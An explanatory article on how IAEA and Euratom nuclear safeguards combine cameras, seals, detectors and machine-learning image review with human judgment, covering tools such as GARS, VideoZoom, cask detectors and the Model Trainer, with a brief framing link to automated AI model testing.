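# How IAEA Safeguards Divide Work Between Monitoring Equipment and Human Judgment, and What Carries Over to Automated AI Model Testing

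## What the IAEA checks, with what equipment, and who decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization headquartered in Vienna. Its statute, in force since 1957, directs it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. The second task led to safeguards, the measures the agency uses to verify that states do not use civilian nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, wrote in *Viewpoint* that 192 states were under safeguards.

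Cameras, seals and radiation detectors do much of the monitoring at nuclear sites, running unattended for weeks or months at a time. An inspector later reviews the recordings, colleagues in Vienna weigh them against whatever else the agency knows about the state, and in the worst case governments vote on what to do. AI testing now has a similar split, with AI agents running tests on other AI models and people having to decide which results to read and what to conclude from them. How much of the nuclear arrangement could work for AI testing depends on what the people in it do.

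Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

### What a state declares and what the IAEA verifies

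Safeguards start with a declaration, in which a state or facility operator tells the IAEA about its nuclear material, facilities and operations. Accounting reports give the quantities of nuclear material and the changes in them. Design information describes each facility. Under rules dating from 1992, a state should send this information as soon as it decides to build, whereas the older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The state must also let inspectors in to check what it has declared. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location where nuclear material is regularly used, all listed in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

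After receiving the declaration, the agency tries to establish that nobody has diverted the declared material from peaceful use or used a declared facility to produce or process material without declaring it.

A declaration can pass both checks and still mislead, because every listed item may exist as described while an unlisted building holds more nuclear material. Safeguards staff therefore distinguish a declaration's correctness from its completeness. For its first decades, the system concentrated on declared facilities and so mostly on correctness. The agency then discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in 1993 it began a program to improve its ability to detect them. The main result was a new legal instrument, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997.

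The older instrument, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, is a treaty that gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The newer one, the additional protocol, is added to a state's existing agreement. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including places where the state has declared no nuclear material, and the agency uses it to look for undeclared activity. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that on 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had additional protocols.

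The difference affects what the agency concludes about a country each year. In its summary of the official Safeguards Statement for 2024, the IAEA listed 31 states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol, and concluded only that their declared material had remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws the stronger "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, only for states with both instruments in force, and not for all of those. The EU (2026), in a statement to the Board on the results for 2025, counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 for which the agency was still evaluating the evidence. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA has told the Board that until this changes it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities.

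A few states fall outside this scheme. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials, and the five nuclear-weapon states volunteer some of their civilian sites. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a protocol that suspends most of the procedures. The original version of that protocol also suspended the IAEA's right to inspect. Fifteen states still had that version in 2024, and although they are under little suspicion, the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them because it has no right to check.

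### How much material matters, and how soon

No inspectorate can account for every gram, so the agency uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20 percent.

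The uranium figure is for uranium-235 only, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. One significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment (25 divided by 0.20) and about 42 kilograms at 60 percent. The IAEA estimated that in mid-June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

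As Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the significant quantity is a planning number for inspections and includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacturing. People often mistake it for the least material that a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget could hardly cover, and that this makes any change a political matter among the member states. The doubling is a rough guide at best, because the agency now sets the frequency of its checks state by state. The underlying objection is still serious, because if a state can build a weapon with less than a significant quantity, safeguards could meet their own goal and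 miss the diversion.

Detection also has to come in time. A state that has taken nuclear material must still turn it into the metal parts of a weapon, and the agency estimates how long that would take for each form of material. If the agency detects the diversion only after those parts exist, other governments have very little room to act. For one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month. When Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency stopped its inspections, and by the end of July it was reminding Iran that a check of the highly enriched uranium was already overdue. The IAEA told its Board that the longer it goes without verifying an inventory, the greater the risk that it cannot give any assurance about it.

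Agency staff use judgment to decide how often to check and with what equipment. They identify the technically plausible routes by which a given state could get material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, and as long term if it would take five years or more. The agency checks short routes, and routes that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. Staff do not consider whether the state wants a weapon in this analysis.

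Even a well-timed inspection shows only one moment. The IAEA glossary lists ways a state might hide a diversion, several of which rely on the gap between visits. A facility could borrow material from another site during an inspection and return it afterwards, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or remove material a little at a time so that no single count looks wrong. The agency therefore wants an unbroken record, which it calls continuity of knowledge, showing that whatever inspectors verified earlier has not changed since. Few organizations could keep such a record with people alone.

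### Why machines do the watching

Refueling a light water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, can take weeks. Operators of the Canadian CANDU design replace fuel bundles several times a day all year, so there is no single refueling period for an inspector to attend. Some of the most important areas are too radioactive for anyone to enter. The agency also has few inspectors and adds new ones slowly. Its introductory course lasts six months, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. Massimo Aparo, who heads the Department of Safeguards, told Madden that the conditions for the work are more complex, technically demanding and financially strained than ever.

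The equipment comes in four main kinds, which the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes in some detail.

- A surveillance camera, in a housing that reveals tampering, takes still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more.
- A seal on a container, a door or a piece of equipment does not keep anyone out, but an inspector can tell from it whether somebody has opened what it closes.
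- A radiation detector measures neutrons or gamma rays, and so registers the movement of spent fuel through places where no inspector can go.
- A data link sends encrypted records from the site to IAEA offices, which saves an inspector the trip to collect them and lets staff notice failing equipment early.

The agency combines cameras with radiation detectors because a camera records movement but cannot measure radiation, while a detector registers a jump in radiation without showing what caused it. With both records, an inspector can usually work out what happened, and must then judge whether it fits what the operator declared. Software helps by picking out the images that show movement.

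The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance, measurement systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025, based on the number of failures relative to the number of uses. This figure measures whether the devices worked, not whether anyone read the records correctly. In Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors from reaching some facilities, the agency credits the equipment with helping to preserve continuity of knowledge.

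In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports these totals from a video the agency showed at the symposium's opening in Vienna on 9 November 2026.

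The official figures for 2024 were close to these, with more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per location on average. Sensitive sites get far more attention than small laboratories, but the average gives an idea of how much time the cameras and seals have to cover. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes produces more than 52,000 a year.

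### Who decides

A record from one of these devices can pass through six groups of people before it leads to an international dispute, but very few records get past the first group.

1. The inspector checks the material and the recordings against the declaration and asks the operator about anything that does not fit.
2. The country officer, who handles the agency's work on a particular state, and the state evaluation group, a team of safeguards staff with the relevant expertise, weigh all the information about that state and propose findings.
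3. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards, at present Aparo, heads the department and approves the plan for how it will verify each state.
4. The Director General, at present Rafael Mariano Grossi, reports to the member states.
5. The Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report it to the United Nations.
6. The UN Security Council can order the state to act and can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members uses a veto.

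Through the fourth step, the people involved, up to the Director General, are international civil servants whose job is to establish what the agency can and cannot verify. From the fifth step on, governments decide, through the Board and the Security Council. On 9 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA reported that it could not verify the status of some Iranian facilities and their material, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against. Because both hold vetoes on the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely.

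Some steps along this route are human checkpoints, where a named person or body must make a judgment before a record or finding moves on. An inspector's decision to accept or reject the operator's explanation for an unusual picture is a checkpoint, and so is a Board vote. A camera storing the picture and software marking it as unusual are not checkpoints. Sending someone a copy of the result does not count either, because the finding would move on without them. In each case, beginning at a spent fuel pond, the task is to identify these checkpoints and the evidence people had when they made their judgments.

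## Reviewing camera images of a spent fuel pond

Operators keep used reactor fuel under water in a spent fuel pond for around five years before moving it to storage. The fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant could separate. It is also so radioactive that it has to travel in a flask, a heavy shielded container that many countries call a cask, which has to be lifted by crane. Moving a flask is a large, slow operation, so a camera with a view of the pond and its surroundings can record it, but someone still has to recognize it in the images.

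The European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops software for the people who review these images. Several of its studies concern Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which uses the same review software as the IAEA. Lombardi and Versino's *Tracking Nuclear Material at Low Frame Rate and Numerous False Detections* (2007) puts Euratom's staff at about 200 inspectors for more than 1,000 nuclear sites.

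### From the camera to the inspector's screen

Safeguards cameras take still pictures because stills use less battery power than film and are easier to process. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the IAEA's surveillance team in 2016, explained that the interval between pictures depends on how quickly somebody could move material. An enrichment plant needs more frequent pictures than a storage area, where an operator who has to set up a crane first will probably still be at work when the camera takes its next picture.

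In the plants that Lombardi and Versino studied, the camera took one picture every three to ten minutes, and about 20,000 pictures accumulated before anyone reviewed them. That many pictures cover between six weeks and four and a half months, so an inspector may first see an event long after it happened.

The pictures have to be safe from interference until inspectors review them. A protected core inside the camera's tamper-revealing housing guards the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys. Three layers of cryptographic protection keep the pictures confidential and let the IAEA verify that they are authentic. Without authentication, an operator could replace pictures of suspicious activity with pictures from an uneventful week. An authentic picture faithfully records what was in front of the lens, but an inspector can still overlook or misread it.

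Software first picks out the pictures that show movement. An inspector can then review the pictures at the site during a visit or, where a data link transmits them, at an IAEA office.

### The flask's route and the missing step

*VideoZoom* (Blunsden and Versino, 2011) describes how a flask normally moves through such a plant. The camera's view covers a hatch through which flasks enter and leave, a decontamination area, and the pond. A complete visit has six steps.

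1. The flask enters through the hatch.
2. It reaches the decontamination area.
3. It enters the pond.
4. It leaves the pond.
5. It returns to the decontamination area.
6. It leaves through the hatch.

When inspectors find a picture of one of these steps, they annotate it with a label such as "pond entry" and, if necessary, a comment. The annotated pictures, in chronological order, make up the review report. The other pictures in the batch show either no change or something irrelevant, such as a passing trolley, a crane moving without a load or a change in the lighting.

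The steps can only happen in this order, so a gap in the report is noticeable. Lombardi and Versino reproduce a specimen report from a plant that can handle two flasks at once. One flask comes through the hatch in picture 583 and is in decontamination by picture 585. A second does the same in pictures 611 and 612. A flask enters the pond in picture 1220, leaves it in 1398 and is back in decontamination in 1400. The other flask is in the pond in picture 1465.

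Suppose the inspector had scrolled past picture 1398. The report would then show a flask entering the pond and, 180 pictures later, a flask arriving in decontamination, with no record of one leaving the pond or coming through the hatch in between. The inspector would know that an exit was missing and would look for it in the 179 pictures between the two entries. The same reasoning works across batches. If the last report ended with a flask in the pond, the next one has to begin with the flask there.

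This check catches single mistakes well. It fails if the inspector misses a whole visit, because a report missing all six steps still looks orderly. Lombardi and Versino acknowledge this, and add that in their experiments no wrong sequence stayed consistent to the end of a review. Reviews are harder when a plant has two flasks in progress, because the flasks look alike and the inspector has to work out which one each event belongs to.

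The inspector can check the results of the picture review against the operator's declaration. If the operator declared three flask movements and the inspector's report lists two, either the inspector missed one or the declaration is wrong, and the inspector has to go back to the pictures and perhaps ask the operator. A flask that appears in the pictures but not in the declaration is an anomaly that someone has to explain. If the operator leaves a movement out of the declaration and the inspector misses every picture of it, the declaration and the report agree, and only other equipment, such as seals and radiation detectors, could show that anything was wrong.

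Inspectors did this reasoning largely in their heads. In 2011, those who tried the Joint Research Centre's new software said it did not help them check, for instance, that one flask had come out of the pond before another went in. Most of their suggestions concerned the review report. They wanted it to show their full comments and make it easier to work through the events one by one, because in real reviews they often rewrite the standard labels to add detail.

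### How the standard filter selects pictures

Nobody looks closely at all 20,000 pictures. For more than two decades safeguards inspectorates reviewed them with a program called General Advanced Review Software (GARS), whose main filter is scene change detection. Before a review, the inspector draws one or more areas of interest on a reference picture, typically around the hatch, the decontamination area and the pond. For each area, the software averages the brightness of all the pixels and compares the result with the average for the picture before. If B(k) is the average brightness of the area in picture k, and T is a threshold, the software flags picture k when

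|B(k) − B(k−1)| > T.

Suppose an object covers 2 percent of an area of interest and changes the brightness of those pixels by 50 units on a 256-level scale. The area's average brightness then changes by 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit. Software with a threshold of 2 units would not flag the picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag it, but would also flag every picture in which a change in lighting makes the whole area one unit brighter. The filter can't distinguish the two cases because the average changes by the same amount in both.

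The size of the area matters as much as the threshold. If the inspector shrinks the area around the object to a quarter of its former size, the object covers 8 percent of it and moves the average by 4 units. A smaller area is therefore more sensitive to changes inside it, but it leaves more of the picture outside. Changes can also cancel out. When a flask moves within the area against an even background, it darkens one patch and brightens another by about the same amount, so the average hardly changes.

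For safeguards, missing a flask is much worse than reviewing an irrelevant picture, so Lombardi and Versino set the threshold low enough to catch every known event. At that setting, more than 95 percent of the flagged pictures were false alarms. The filter still typically cuts the number of pictures an inspector has to review from 20,000 to about 2,000, though fewer than 100 of those matter.

How many pictures the filter flags depends heavily on how a person has set it. The 2007 study and the 2011 report each used five batches of real images, which are almost certainly the same because their sizes match exactly. In 2007, with three areas and low thresholds, the filter produced 1,493 false alarms in the batch of 20,160 pictures and 6,952 across all five batches. In 2011, with areas chosen to suit events at the hatch and the pond, it flagged a total of 577 pictures in that batch and 2,914 across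 all five.

Drawing the areas therefore requires judgment before the inspector has seen any flagged pictures. Versino (2014), in *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, notes that it takes specific knowledge of the process under review. It also relies on an assumption about where important events happen. The Joint Research Centre considers this effective for regular processes but unsafe for irregular ones, which may take place outside the chosen areas. Anyone trying to hide a movement would have good reason to avoid the usual route. The camera would still record that movement, because it captures the whole scene, but the filter would not flag the picture for the inspector.

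Lombardi and Versino tried to reduce the false alarms by making more use of what inspectors expect. Their program learned the order and timing of events from earlier review reports. In one example, a flask stayed in the pond for about 187 pictures on average, so the program looked for an exit about that long after each entry. It showed the inspector the most likely flagged picture first, and if the inspector rejected it, the program offered the next. On the real images, this cut the false alarms to between 8 and 38 percent of their previous number without missing a known event.

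The two researchers acknowledge that, in exchange for this gain, the program would filter out irregular behavior. They also tried letting it interpret the flagged pictures without an inspector confirming each step. False alarms then caused it to report an overwhelming number of flask visits that never took place, and the researchers concluded that a person had to stay involved.

### VideoZoom and the whole picture

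VideoZoom, the prototype that Blunsden and Versino built, instead assumes nothing about where an important event will happen. It compares each pixel with the same pixel in the previous picture and counts it as changed if the two differ by more than 20 units. The object in the example above changed its pixels by 50 units, so it would register however little of the picture it covered, while a uniform lighting change of one unit would not.

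VideoZoom can also miss objects that look similar to their background. A dark flask against a dark wall might change its pixels by only 15 units, and VideoZoom would then miss it even if it filled half the view. With the standard filter, the average of a half-filled area would move by 7.5 units, which could well be enough to flag the picture.

Looking for changes across the whole image produces far too many to inspect one at a time, so VideoZoom groups them into summaries. It treats neighboring changed pixels as one region and tracks that region from picture to picture as long as it moves continuously. When something later changes in the same place, the program starts a new summary, so that a flask entering the pond and the same flask leaving it are not drawn on top of each other.

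The inspector sees the summaries in a grid, in chronological order, and zooms in on any that look interesting. Each summary has four layers.

- The blocks layer divides the view into a 10 by 10 grid and colors the squares in which something changed.
- The tubes layer draws all the changed regions on a simplified background and colors them by time.
- The cut-outs layer places photographic fragments of the changed regions on that background.
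- The picture wall shows the camera's own pictures, leaving out near-duplicates, which the inspector can still call up.

Inspectors can add labels only on the picture wall, so each label refers to an original picture rather than a drawing derived from it. The software also records which groups of pictures inspectors have opened in detail.

### The test of November 2011

Three Euratom inspectors tried VideoZoom in November 2011 on five sets of real surveillance images from two plants. They first had one to two hours of training on the software and the layout of the plants. One inspector (X) reviewed all five sets, but the other two (Y and Z) had time only for sets A1 and A4. The table also gives the number of pictures that the standard filter flagged in each set.

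| Set | Pictures | Hatch and pond events | Flagged by standard filter | VideoZoom summaries | Review time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20,160 | 34 | 577 | 292 | X 39:19, Y 49:10, Z 62:13 |
| A2 | 15,661 | 2 | 179 | 85 | X 10:43 |
| A4 | 16,022 | 0, plus 1 planted anomaly | 701 | 450 | X 12:22, Y 54:42, Z 94:53 |
| B1 | 16,020 | 62 | 986 | 418 | X 54:24 |
| B2 | 15,446 | 23 | 471 | 233 | X 27:41 |

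All three inspectors reviewed set A1 accurately. VideoZoom gave them 292 summaries to consider, about half the 577 pictures the standard filter flagged, and the ratio was similar over the five sets together. This may not have saved them any work, because a summary can stand for many pictures, and the inspectors moved among the summaries and zoomed in and out. Blunsden and Versino counted how many separate views each inspector stopped at. The counts for set A1 were 477, 679 and 563, an average of 573, which is almost the same as the number of flagged pictures. Inspector X stopped at far fewer views than there were flagged pictures in B1 and B2, but at more in A2. The report gives no review times for the standard tool on the same images, so the test cannot show whether VideoZoom was faster.

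Set A4 tested whether a reviewer would notice a flask taking an unexpected route, not the security of the camera. Without telling the inspectors, the researchers copied a flask from another set of images and pasted it where no flask should have been, away from the hatch and the pond and outside the areas that inspectors normally draw. Blunsden and Versino conclude that the standard tool would never have shown this event to an inspector.

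Inspectors Y and Z annotated the flask. Inspector X opened the relevant group of pictures on the picture wall, looked at it in detail, and moved on without annotating anything. The reason is unclear, according to the report. X may not have noticed the flask, may have thought it harmless, or may have been unsure what to call it, although the menu included the label "other" for non-standard events. The software had brought the pictures to the screen, but X still had to judge what they meant. If the program had not recorded what X opened, the researchers could not have known whether X had missed the flask or never opened the pictures.

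It also weakens one of the report's own arguments. Blunsden and Versino point out that on set A4 inspector Z looked at nearly four times as many views as X, and they suggest that a reviewer who relies on the summaries can do less work and still do it correctly. But X, who took 12 minutes, left out the flask, while Y found it in 55 minutes and Z in 95. One case can't show that speed was the cause, but the comparison does not support the idea that the quick review was as good as the slower ones.

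The test used three inspectors and one planted flask, a sample too small, according to the report, for statistically meaningful conclusions. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Regardless of sample size, the test still shows that a filter restricted to certain areas excludes events outside them, and that a tool covering the whole image can bring such events to an inspector's attention.

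Events were also more frequent in the test sets than in ordinary batches. Blunsden and Versino put the share of relevant pictures in an ordinary batch at less than 0.01 percent, or fewer than two in 20,000. The five test sets contained 121 hatch and pond events in 83,309 pictures, about 0.15 percent, or roughly fifteen times that rate. Lombardi and Versino had given a looser figure of under 1 percent, which the sets do satisfy. Inspectors who find an event every few hundred pictures are regularly reminded that the search is worthwhile, and it may be harder to stay alert through a batch in which almost nothing happens. Sets A2 and A4 came closest to such a batch.

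The report called VideoZoom too slow for routine use, because preparing about 16,000 pictures took several hours of computing. A group of IAEA inspectors later tried it, with results that Versino described as promising, and the agency started a project to develop it for its current cameras. *VideoZoom Roadmap* (Ghiringhelli and Versino, 2018) proposed that the software should also find events similar to the one an inspector was looking at, and should learn what to recommend from the inspector's clicks, annotations and time spent on each item. This would speed up the search for familiar events. It might also bring back some of the reliance on inspectors' expectations that VideoZoom was designed to remove, because the software would have little data on things inspectors had ignored.

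### From GARS to Next Generation Surveillance Review

*Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the IAEA had introduced a new generation of digital cameras, but its inspectors were still using GARS to review the images. The program could detect scene changes, black images and gaps in the series. Black images and gaps might mean that a camera had failed or that someone had interfered with it. The rest of the review depended on people looking through the images, which Cui and colleagues called laborious and prone to error.

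IAEA inspectors said that transfers of spent fuel from the pond to dry storage were among the most time-consuming events to review. A single cask can take one to two weeks to move. People, cranes, containers and fuel assemblies are all in motion, and the inspector has to follow the cask from one camera's view to another's while under pressure to finish quickly. A filter that reacts to any change in brightness is of limited use here because something changes in nearly every picture.

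Next Generation Surveillance Review is the replacement for GARS. GARS had become difficult to maintain and no longer suited the way inspectors worked, according to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, a paper by IAEA and European Commission staff (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021). The new program plays images from several cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow a cask across the hall. It also detects motion better, saves unfinished reviews and produces a fuller report. Inspectors who took part in acceptance testing expected it to shorten reviews significantly.

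The IAEA finished the core of the program in May 2021 and authorized it for all reviews at its headquarters, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a development plan. The program needed further tests before inspectors could use it on their portable computers, and the agency expected to complete them in the third quarter of 2022. The agency also planned to add VideoZoom's functions by the end of 2023, if that proved realistic. The Joint Research Centre's page on VideoZoom describes the integration as under way, but the IAEA's August 2025 account of its surveillance tools does not mention it.

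The new program still uses areas of interest. Thomas and colleagues describe it as a way to monitor relevant objects as they move through these areas, and its basic analyses are similar to those in GARS. An inspector who draws an area in the wrong place can still miss activity outside it, unless another function of the program detects it. The most important addition so far is image recognition, which selects pictures by the objects in them. The IAEA had built it into the program by August 2025.

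## Machine learning that sorts the images before inspectors see them

Scene change detection and VideoZoom both apply a rule written by a person, which registers a change when the brightness changes by more than a set amount. Image recognition relies on examples instead. People label pictures as showing a cask or not, and a training program adjusts a classifier's many internal values until its output matches the labels as often as possible. The classifier then gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the pictures labeled "cask", and the software flags the picture if the score is above a threshold.

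A classifier avoids some of the old filter's weaknesses. It should give about the same score when the lights in the hall change, provided the training pictures included different lighting. A cask that stands still for a day produces no change between pictures, but a classifier can still find it in each one.

A classifier's mistakes are harder to foresee, though. The formula for scene change detection shows in advance which objects are too small or too faint to trigger it. A classifier may contain millions of adjusted values, and in practice the only way to find out what it misses is to test it on pictures. The results are weak evidence of how it will perform on pictures of a different kind. If an operator moved material in a container of an unfamiliar shape, the change in brightness might well trigger scene change detection, while a classifier trained on casks might give the picture a score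 near zero.

### The IAEA's cask detectors

The IAEA started with spent fuel casks because inspectors take so long to review their movements. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes early work on CANDU and light water reactors and their dry stores. The team used a convolutional neural network, a model that detects small visual patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. On 475 surveillance images, it identified and located casks with a mean average precision of 92.9 percent.

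The 92.9 percent figure is an average precision, not the share of casks that the network found. A detector of this kind draws boxes around what it identifies as casks and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. To calculate average precision, the tester goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest and, at each correct box, notes the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that were correct. The tester then adds up these values and divides by the number of real casks, so a cask that the detector never finds counts as zero. Some versions of the measure smooth the values first. If there are several kinds of object, the tester calculates the average precision for each kind and takes the mean.

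Two very different detectors can therefore have the same average precision. If there are 100 casks, a detector that finds 93, misses seven and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 93 percent. A detector that finds 60 casks, then draws 17 wrong boxes, then finds the remaining 40 also has an average precision of about 93 percent. The second is clearly better for safeguards, because it misses no casks and gives the inspector only 17 unnecessary boxes to check.

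The 2021 work also included a recurrent neural network, which can use the order of the pictures it processes. It had some initial success in indicating when a cask entered or left a pool, which a single picture often cannot show. An inspector who started one of these models at the beginning of a review might wait a long time for the results, so Thomas and colleagues proposed running the models as soon as the pictures reached IAEA headquarters.

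By 2024 the agency had built this arrangement. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step system for following casks at CANDU plants from the pond to dry storage.

1. A camera at the plant transmits its pictures to the IAEA.
2. Dedicated servers run the trained models on them automatically.
3. The review program, Next Generation Surveillance Review, flags the events that the models have detected.
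4. The program can also create a report template, already filled in with activities from a predefined list, which the inspector then analyzes and interprets.

Thomas and colleagues report that, in tests, the models detected relevant activities far more accurately than the motion detection that inspectors normally use. It is easy for a model to raise fewer false alarms than motion detection, but much harder for it to miss fewer events inside the areas of interest, because motion detection set to a low threshold can catch every known event there.

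The prefilled template also changes the inspector's job. The inspector now starts by confirming or correcting entries, rather than by finding each event and deciding what to call it, as an empty report requires. This is quicker, and a human still checks the flagged events as long as the inspector really examines the pictures. But reporting an event that fits nothing on the predefined list takes more initiative than before, because the inspector has to add it to a report that already looks complete.

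### A separate model for each camera

Casks at CANDU plants are similar enough for one set of models to serve several sites, but this is not true of many other safeguarded activities. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* explains that uses vary so much between types of facility that each task needs its own training or fine-tuning, and that labeling a large set of pictures for every model is not feasible.

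The Joint Research Centre developed the Next Generation Model Trainer with Euratom and the IAEA. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Within each model, a large vision model that others have already trained on general pictures converts each image into a list of numbers describing its visual content. A small classifier then uses those numbers to sort the images into relevant and irrelevant. Only the classifier has to be trained for the particular camera, and because it is small, it needs relatively few examples.

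Two techniques reduce the labeling further. In active learning, the software selects the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, often those with scores close to the threshold, and the inspector labels only these. In label propagation, the software copies a label from one picture to others that closely resemble it. A fixed camera produces thousands of nearly identical pictures of an idle hall, so the software can copy one "irrelevant" label to many of them.

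Both techniques depend on the classifier already being roughly right. Active learning based on uncertainty shows the inspector images that score near the threshold, so it will not show a strange object that gets a very low score. A wrong label can also spread to every similar picture. Each model covers only an area of interest, so it misses activity elsewhere in the camera's view, as the old filter did.

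Using many small models also means more models to test. The IAEA would need nearly 1,400 to have one for each camera that Xinhua reported, and more where a camera covers several areas. A change to the lighting, the camera's position or the type of cask could make any of these models less reliable.

FatCat, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, needs no labels. It uses multimodal foundation models, which convert both pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. A reviewer types a description, such as "a forklift carrying a drum", and the software retrieves the pictures that match it best. An inspector who becomes suspicious halfway through a review could search for something nobody had thought of when the cameras were installed. The inspector still has to think of what to search for, so FatCat suits an investigation better than a routine check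 for the unexpected.

*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration at a training exercise that produced images similar to those from real safeguards cameras. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. Participants liked the text search. Their reaction is an encouraging sign that the tool is easy to use, but it does not measure how many relevant images a search would miss.

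### What the two inspectorates use

Euratom is further along with the Model Trainer than the IAEA. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), Euratom inspectors were introducing it at installations across the EU in May 2026. They review the footage in Luxembourg, and the models flag periods when something relevant may have happened.

The IAEA's own deployment centers on its cask detectors. By the end of June 2025, it had authorized image analysis by deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The wording suggests that the technology had passed its tests for the Japanese facility but was not yet in routine use there. The IAEA reported that deep learning substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on reviews, but gave no figure. More facilities may have been added since,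 but in mid-2025 the technology covered very few of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where the agency works, even allowing for the many that have no cameras.

The agency also planned to add the Model Trainer to its review program as a second method of detecting objects, alongside its own. Two methods that fail on different pictures would catch more than either alone. If both are trained on similar pictures, they may fail on the same ones, and the second method would add much less.

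In January 2026 the agency made AI one of its strategic initiatives for safeguards, called SGAi. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the aim as identifying uses for AI and putting it into service, with policies and procedures to govern it. The same document lists AI verification tools among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support, which suggests that the agency could not count on its regular budget to pay for them.

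By then, maintaining such tools had become a separate subject. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), issued that February for the November meeting, invited work on deploying AI under the theme of innovation. Under the theme of resilience, it invited work on overseeing AI tools and managing them over their lifetime.

### The 689 events that the software sets aside

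In a published example from Euratom safeguards, the Joint Research Centre reports that its Model Trainer cut the events needing focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, a 98 percent reduction. The Centre says that the tool still spots everything that matters, and that the models go through a long period of testing and validation with inspectors, who keep full control over the outcome of the review.

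The announcement does not say how many of the 11 events were relevant, whether anyone reviewed the other 689, or how often the tool missed something in testing. Evidence on misses has to come from validation, and Casado-Coscolla and colleagues report on a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Even a careful campaign has few relevant events to test. If a camera records 11 relevant events in six months and its model finds all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

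Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, describe this as a general difficulty in the field. Developers usually validate a model by setting aside some data at random and testing the model on it at the end. When the events of interest are rare, the test data contain hardly any of them. Developers may then test on the same few events repeatedly while they improve the model, until the scores partly reflect how well it fits those particular events. A tool that inspectors train interactively can have this problem if they keep correcting a model and checking it against the same pictures. Anderson and colleagues also recommend monitoring models after deployment, because new data may gradually stop resembling the training data.

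Asking why a model gave a particular answer helps less than one might hope. In one reported case, experts expected a good classifier of spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time, to rely on vertical stripes. A model trained on everyday photographs did rely on them, but it classified the spectrograms as curtains.

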